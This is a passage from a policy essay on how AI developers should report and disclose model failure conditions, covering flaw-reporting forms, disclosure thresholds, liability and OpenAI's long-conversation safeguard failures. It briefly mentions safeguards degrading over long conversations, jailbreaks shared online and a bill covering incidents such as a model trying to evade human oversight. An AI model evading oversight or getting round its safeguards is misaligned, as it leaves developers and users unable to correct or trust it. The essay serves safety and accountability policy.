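Most of the 12 reporting systems have a field only for the model's name, or leave further details to an open text box. But a name such as "Claude" covers several model families, each with different versions and modes. People can use them through Anthropic's website, an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or products such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, how the user accessed it and where the user is, because location can determine which laws apply.

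Suppose a model has five versions in use, two reasoning settings and four access routes, which makes 40 combinations. If the failure occurs in 30% of runs under an affected combination, an engineer needs nine runs of that combination for a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking a report that gives only the model's name would therefore take 360 runs, compared with nine if the report also gave the version, reasoning setting and access route. An engineer might understandably try the current version a few times, see nothing wrong and mistakenly close the report.

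A model's failure rate can vary substantially depending on how people access it. Anthropic's 2025 routing error was so rare on Amazon's service that an engineer testing there could easily have concluded that the complaints were wrong. Settings such as the amount of reasoning the model does also affect the failure rate.

A report about a failure condition should also include the number of attempts and a similar case that worked. An invented report about the booking assistant might read: "On November 20, 2026, version 3.2 on the company's website, with default settings, booked the wrong day for 18 of 20 requests that gave the date in figures. When the same requests spelled out the month, it booked the wrong day for 1 of 20." An engineer could repeat that test in an afternoon, but would have almost nothing to start from if told only, "Your assistant can't read dates."

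More fields make a report more useful but make people less likely to finish it. In the consultation, people who file reports wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detail. FLARE-AI, the open-source form that Longpre and colleagues built in response, has 6 required fields and up to 30 in total. It first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These yes-or-no answers determine which further questions appear. If the report involves abuse material, the form stops there and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.

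### When several companies' models share a flaw

Many failure conditions affect models from more than one company. For example, all 18 models in Chroma's tests got worse as inputs grew longer. Currently, a person who finds such a flaw has to report it to each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models. A company may not want to help a rival or reveal that its own model has the problem.

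FLARE-AI produces one report in a standard format that other software can read. The person who wrote it can download it without sending it, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a model, its developer is automatically added to the recipients. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of reports about unfixed flaws.

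FLARE-AI saves some typing, since its form has 6 required fields and the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI Bugcrowd forms together have 17 or 18. The larger benefit is probably that the person reporting a flaw doesn't have to find the forms, work out which flaws each one accepts and guess who else might be affected.

Most developers who receive a shared report would still have to repeat the test on their own models, and some would find nothing. The dramatic patient messages that Gourabathina and colleagues tested, for example, hurt GPT-4o's accuracy much more than MedGemma's. The problem is harder when a company adapts another company's model, because the flaw may come from the original model or from the changes. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work flaws that spread through adapted models and shared training data.

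It is too early to judge whether FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports. Its team has not yet measured reporting rates or how quickly developers respond. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as unclear terms and a missing "unknown" option. Several organisations, including some that helped design the system, have committed to receiving reports through it, but this does not commit them to fixing the flaws or warning users.

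FLARE-AI also does not fulfil a company's legal duties. It doesn't format reports for the EU AI Office or any other regulator, though someone could extend it to do so. A developer that receives a FLARE-AI report about a serious incident would still have to file its own report under Article 55. If the FLARE-AI report described only a narrow reliability failure, the developer could in most cases lawfully keep it private.

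## What should a duty to disclose failure conditions cover?

A duty to disclose should cover failure conditions that could cause serious harm or that affect many people, including those a developer would have found with reasonable testing. Users need a short public notice, while regulators and business customers need the evidence behind it. None of the proposals below would require all of this, and there are good arguments for narrower duties.

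### Proposals for AI so far

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. The developer could block certain users, limit the number of prompts, remove a feature, forbid some uses or shut the model down. It would also notify customers. The paper concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but much of the procedure would also work for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes the same measures in a wider plan and adds that developers need thresholds and continuous monitoring to know when to use them.

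Other proposals start from failures that outsiders find. In a 2025 paper, Longpre and colleagues criticised AI flaw reporting for being neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended coordination centres that would send each report to everyone who had subscribed to its tags. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre's team built in 2026, puts part of this into practice, but it doesn't require developers to tell users anything.

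In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) compared 11 systems that collect reports of harm, near misses or security breaches in fields such as medicine, transport and cybersecurity, and recommended a similar system for AI. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to publish the known limitations and version history of very large or widely used models.

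### Which conditions should trigger a notice?

The simplest rule would cover every failure condition a developer knows about. The transparency bill comes close, because it refers to known limitations without setting a minimum size. Under such a rule, developers couldn't hide a problem by calling it minor, and users could decide which problems matter to them.

The main argument for a threshold is that too many trivial reports would hide the important ones. Gailmard and colleagues would therefore start by requiring reports of only a few narrowly defined, severe events and accepting voluntary reports of everything else. They point out that the US drug regulator, the FDA, began its Sentinel monitoring programme with narrow criteria and widened them as the system matured.

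A threshold could use severity, failure rate or exposure. The table shows three conditions with invented figures.

| Condition | Exposure | Conditional failure rate | Failures per million uses | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking assistant misreads ambiguous dates | 3.6% | 90% | 32,400 | Wrong day booked |
| Health chatbot withdraws emergency advice | 3% | 20% | 6,000 | Late treatment |
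| Health chatbot misreads a rare dosage abbreviation | 0.001% | 50% | 5 | Overdose |

A threshold of 10,000 failures per million uses would catch only the wrong bookings. A rule covering only conditions under which the system fails at least 50% of the time would miss the withdrawn emergency advice, and a rule limited to serious injuries would miss the bookings. It would be better to require a notice if either of two tests is met. The first would cover any condition that makes a serious injury much more likely, however rare the condition is, because a pharmacist who uses the rare abbreviation every day faces a 50% failure rate each time. The second would cover minor failures above a set number.

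Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, prefer a financial threshold, under which companies would tell investors about AI incidents that are "material", meaning important enough to affect an investment decision. Companies already know how to apply that test, and the US markets regulator can enforce it. But five overdoses might not matter to investors in a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so the financial test would be a poor substitute for a safety threshold.

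### Should the duty include failures the developer has not found?

If a duty covers only known failures, a developer can comply by not looking for them. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) modeled this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of the information that companies have, but companies gather more information when they can keep bad results to themselves. A voluntary rule can therefore leave society better off.

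Suppose a test costs $1 million and is equally likely to produce a good or a bad result. A good result would bring in $4 million, and a bad one would cost $6 million in lost sales if the company published it. A company that can stay silent about a bad result expects to gain $1 million by testing. One that must publish expects to lose $2 million, so it doesn't test. If skipping the test carried an expected penalty of $3 million, the company would lose less by testing.

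This example assumes that customers don't punish silence. They might if they knew the company had tested, but they often can't tell a company with bad results from one that never ran the test. The example also leaves out what a company saves by fixing a fault early, which may be a strong reason to test whatever the disclosure rule.

Supporters of a duty to disclose only known failures can argue that it is fairer and easier to enforce than one that also covers foreseeable failures. Emails and test logs can prove what a company knew, while almost any failure looks foreseeable after someone has described it. Under the broader duty, a small developer might also face a penalty for missing something that only a large laboratory could have found.

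Even so, several lawmakers and scholars have gone beyond the risks a developer actually knows about. Colorado's 2024 AI law covered "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of discrimination, according to Practice Source's *Colorado enacts consumer protections for artificial intelligence*. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that injures someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.

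Regulators could define "reasonable testing" more clearly by keeping a public list of failure conditions that testers have confirmed in similar products. Each developer would have to test for the listed conditions, check its own complaints and logs, and try a few standard alterations of ordinary inputs. A health chatbot's developer would now have to simulate patients who play down their symptoms, which takes a few hours. A carmaker that doesn't test 3-centimetre reflective strips has a much weaker excuse today than it would have had before Kidd and Spivey's study.

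### What should the notice contain?

A complete notice would state the condition under which the system fails, the failure rate under that condition and its uncertainty, the extent of exposure, and the consequence of failure. It would also give the affected versions, advice to follow until the repair, the remedy, and the date.

The duty could arguably require less, because users mainly need the condition, the consequence and the advice, and a developer can write those down long before it has measured a failure rate. US vehicle recall reports omit both the conditional failure rate and exposure, yet they still lead to repairs. However, reports are hard to interpret without figures on use, a limitation that Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal.

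The best compromise is to put the condition, consequence and advice at the top and the measurements below. A developer that hasn't measured something should have to write "not measured", so that customers know what to ask for.

### A notice for ChatGPT's long conversations

OpenAI's public statements on long conversations show how much of such a notice one developer already publishes. The table combines statements from August 2025, October 2025 and May 2026, and covers conversations about suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI used as its example.

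| Field | What OpenAI has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Many messages over a long period, with no number of messages or tokens | Partly complete |
| Conditional failure rate | Under 5% in a hard set of long conversations in October 2025; a 50% improvement in other tests in May 2026, with no starting rate | Partly complete |
| Uncertainty of the rate | No interval and no number of long conversations tested | Empty |
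| Exposure | 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but no share of these that become long | Partly complete |
| Consequence | ChatGPT may first suggest a hotline and later give an answer that goes against its safeguards | Complete |
| Versions | The October figures concern a GPT-5 update; the August statement names no affected version | Partly complete |
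| Interim advice | No instructions to users about long conversations | Empty |
| Remedy | Updates in October 2025 and May 2026, with no statement that the problem is fixed | Partly complete |
| Date of notice | August 26, 2025, with further statements on October 27, 2025, and May 14, 2026 | Complete |

Only two of the nine rows are complete. That is still more than many developers publish, and no law clearly required OpenAI to use this format.

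The missing number of tests matters because a failure rate is less certain when it comes from fewer tests. If OpenAI had seen 4 failures in 100 conversations, the true rate on that kind of conversation could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. With 40 failures in 1,000, the range would be about 3% to 5%. Judging the answers adds more uncertainty, since clinicians who rated responses in OpenAI's related mental-health tests agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

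The exposure figure is useful as a rough upper limit. If OpenAI's estimate is right, no more than about 0.15% of users in a given week have a long conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI could probably estimate the share more precisely from its own records by counting how many of those conversations pass 50 or 200 messages.

To complete the failure rate, OpenAI could make the same risky request at messages 2, 50 and 200 of several hundred simulated conversations. If 12 of 400 trials at message 200 produced unsafe answers, the rate would be 3%, with a range of about 1.6% to 5.2%. Comparing that rate with the one at message 2 would show how much of it was due to conversation length, and the result at message 50 would help OpenAI decide where a warning should start.

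OpenAI took measures of its own while it worked on the problem. In August, it described reminders to take a break during very long sessions. It then announced a plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and it released the first GPT-5 update on October 3, according to its system card addendum. But a user who read all of these pages would still not know what to do differently.

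That advice is hard to write. O'Brien and colleagues list automatic session resets among the measures a developer can take, but a new session could also remove earlier signs of distress from the model's context. A safer instruction would be: "In a crisis, contact a hotline or someone you trust, even if ChatGPT has been helpful so far." This would be sensible whichever of the two problems is more common.

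### Who should receive the notice?

Companies can be more candid when they report only to a regulator, because they can hand over test prompts, internal doubts and usage figures without giving them to rivals or attackers. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to send summaries of catastrophic risk assessments in confidence, according to Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026). A bill from Senator Moran would also require companies to tell officials first about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight, and the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the gravest threats, PYMNTS reported.

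Business customers are often best placed to prevent harm, since they can change a product's instructions or switch to another model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sorting customers into individual subscribers, commercial users and safety-critical users, such as the makers of mental-health apps. The developer would contact the safety-critical group first and discuss replacements. An email and a public announcement might be enough for individual subscribers.

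The best argument for telling everyone is that some people at risk aren't customers, such as a pedestrian in front of a car. Publication also puts pressure on developers. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the transparency bill, told Bloomberg Government that transparency encourages companies to compete on safety (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*). Outside researchers benefit too. Gailmard and colleagues describe how researchers have searched the FDA's public reports for previously undetected drug interactions.

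A duty to disclose could serve all of these audiences. The public could get a page, business customers the test results for their version, and the regulator everything. Particular details would then be secret, but the existence of the failure condition would not.

### When should it appear, and when should it end?

Deadlines in related laws range from New York's 72 hours for critical safety incidents to the 90 days that Colorado's 2024 law allowed for disclosing a discrimination risk. If a condition causes 80 failures a day, 400 failures will occur before a notice sent after five days, and 7,200 before one sent after 90 days.

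Developers can reasonably ask for time to check suspected conditions, because many disappear when tested on new cases. A two-step deadline would give them that time. The developer could publish a preliminary notice within five working days of reproducing the failure on new cases, and add the measurements within a month. The deadline should not depend on when the developer decides that the problem is serious. Waymo took eight weeks to decide on its construction-zone recall, and its report was still on time.

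If a developer never tried to reproduce an outsider's report, the time limit for disclosure would never begin. The duty therefore also needs a deadline for investigating credible reports, perhaps two weeks for those involving possible injury.

After a repair, the developer should keep the notice, mark it "repaired in version 3.3" and add the test results, because some customers may still use version 3.2 and the failure may return. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers involved before a developer restores a model after a catastrophic risk. For lesser failures, the developer could run the tests itself and publish the number of trials. If it releases a new version without retesting, the notice should stay open, marked "not retested on this version".

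### Would disclosure help attackers?

Some notices could help attackers. A description of how safeguards weaken in long conversations might encourage someone to try very long conversations, and an exact sequence of messages would be even more useful to them. But this is a weak objection to disclosing most failure conditions, because an attacker gains little from knowing, for example, that a booking assistant misreads dates such as 04/05.

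For the sensitive cases, software companies already have a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the affected companies first and publishes it later, so they have time to fix it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is harder with AI because rival developers may need to discuss fixes with one another. They think this could require outside incentives, such as regulation.

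The public notice could name the condition in general terms straight away, while the regulator and affected developers receive the test prompts. OpenAI did something similar when it disclosed the problem with long conversations without publishing messages that trigger it. The delay before publishing further details needs a fixed limit, or a company could postpone publication forever by saying the repair is unfinished. The details may not stay secret anyway, since Longpre and colleagues note that people already post many jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, on social media.

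### Would it reveal trade secrets?

A notice describes what a product does, which customers can often find out by using it. It doesn't need to include the model's code, training data or internal design. Exposure figures are more sensitive because they can reveal how many people use a feature, but a range such as "1% to 5% of conversations" would reveal little.

The supporting evidence may still contain legitimate company secrets, which a regulator can keep confidential. But protecting too much, as the redactions in Tesla's crash reports do, leaves outsiders with little information to identify a failure condition.

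### Would users get too many warnings?

Open Casebook's *Products Liability* explains that each extra warning costs a company very little, so after an accident it is easy to argue that the company should have added one. Companies that fear lawsuits could therefore list every weakness they can think of, which would make alarm fatigue worse.

The threshold for notices would reduce their number, and developers could show ordinary users only a short list with a link to the full one. For this to work, courts and regulators must not dismiss a disclosure merely because it appeared only in the full list.

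### Would lawsuits discourage testing?

This is the most serious objection, because a duty that reduced testing could leave users worse informed. A company's own test results can help an injured person prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. They can also expose the company to punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be worse for AI than for products such as cars or chemicals, because regulators can already demand tests from the makers of those products.

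Strict liability removes this problem in Polinsky and Shavell (2006), an earlier version of the economic model. A strictly liable company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, so in the model it gains nothing by hiding a risk. Ramakrishnan is less optimistic, because proof that a company knew about a danger would still tend to increase damages in practice, and strict liability would make evidence that the product caused harm even more costly to the company.

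Another option is to give prompt reports legal protection. In US aviation, people who report safety problems to a NASA-run system get protection from civil liability and from penalties such as suspension of a flying certificate. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture. They suggest shielding AI companies from punitive enforcement if the companies report promptly and openly and there was no wilful negligence or misconduct.

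Legal protection for companies that disclose failures should not cancel compensation for the people those failures injured. A patient injured by a chatbot's failure on Friday has lost just as much if the developer discloses it on Monday. A narrower rule could protect companies that report promptly from fines and punitive damages but still let injured people claim compensation, while companies that concealed the failure would pay extra. Testing and reporting would then usually cost less than hiding the result.

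Lawsuits also make information public. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly. The public might have heard neither account without the lawsuit. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules will be enough, and wants independent reviewers with legal power to check that developers investigate risks properly.

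### Do models change too fast for notices?

A developer may replace a model within months, so a report that takes a year to write could describe a model nobody uses. This is a good reason to require dated notices, short deadlines and automatic retests, but a weaker reason to oppose disclosure, because the developer can rerun a saved set of test conversations on each new version.

The exact failure rate usually goes out of date sooner than the condition under which a system fails. Performance on long inputs has improved a great deal, but developers would still be wise to check it in every new model. Updating the newest model also doesn't help business customers whose software depends on an old one.

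### Can a warning replace a repair?

A developer might publish a notice and leave the fault in place. Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of US law that courts can choose to follow, addresses this problem. According to a comment on that section, quoted in *Remove Child Before Washing*, a maker should adopt a safer design if it can reasonably do so and a warning would leave a significant part of the risk. Warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough. The previous *Restatement* allowed a warning to make up for a design flaw.

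FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which a man fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim despite seeing a prominent warning against it. The warning included a picture of someone thrown into the air by an explosion. The tyre exploded and caused permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the clear warning did not protect the manufacturer from liability.

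By the same reasoning, the booking assistant's developer could not simply warn customers about ambiguous dates, because the assistant could prevent most of the errors with one extra message asking, "Do you mean 4 May or 5 April?" The answer is less clear for long conversations. Ending every conversation after 50 messages would be easy, but it isn't obviously safer, because it might cut off a person in distress.

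Courts have not settled whether AI models count as products for this purpose, although Ramakrishnan reports that a trial court treated chatbots as products in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The principle helps only after someone has been hurt and sues. A disclosure law could apply it sooner by requiring every notice to include a repair date or an explanation of why no reasonable repair exists. Regulators could then challenge the explanation before anyone is injured.
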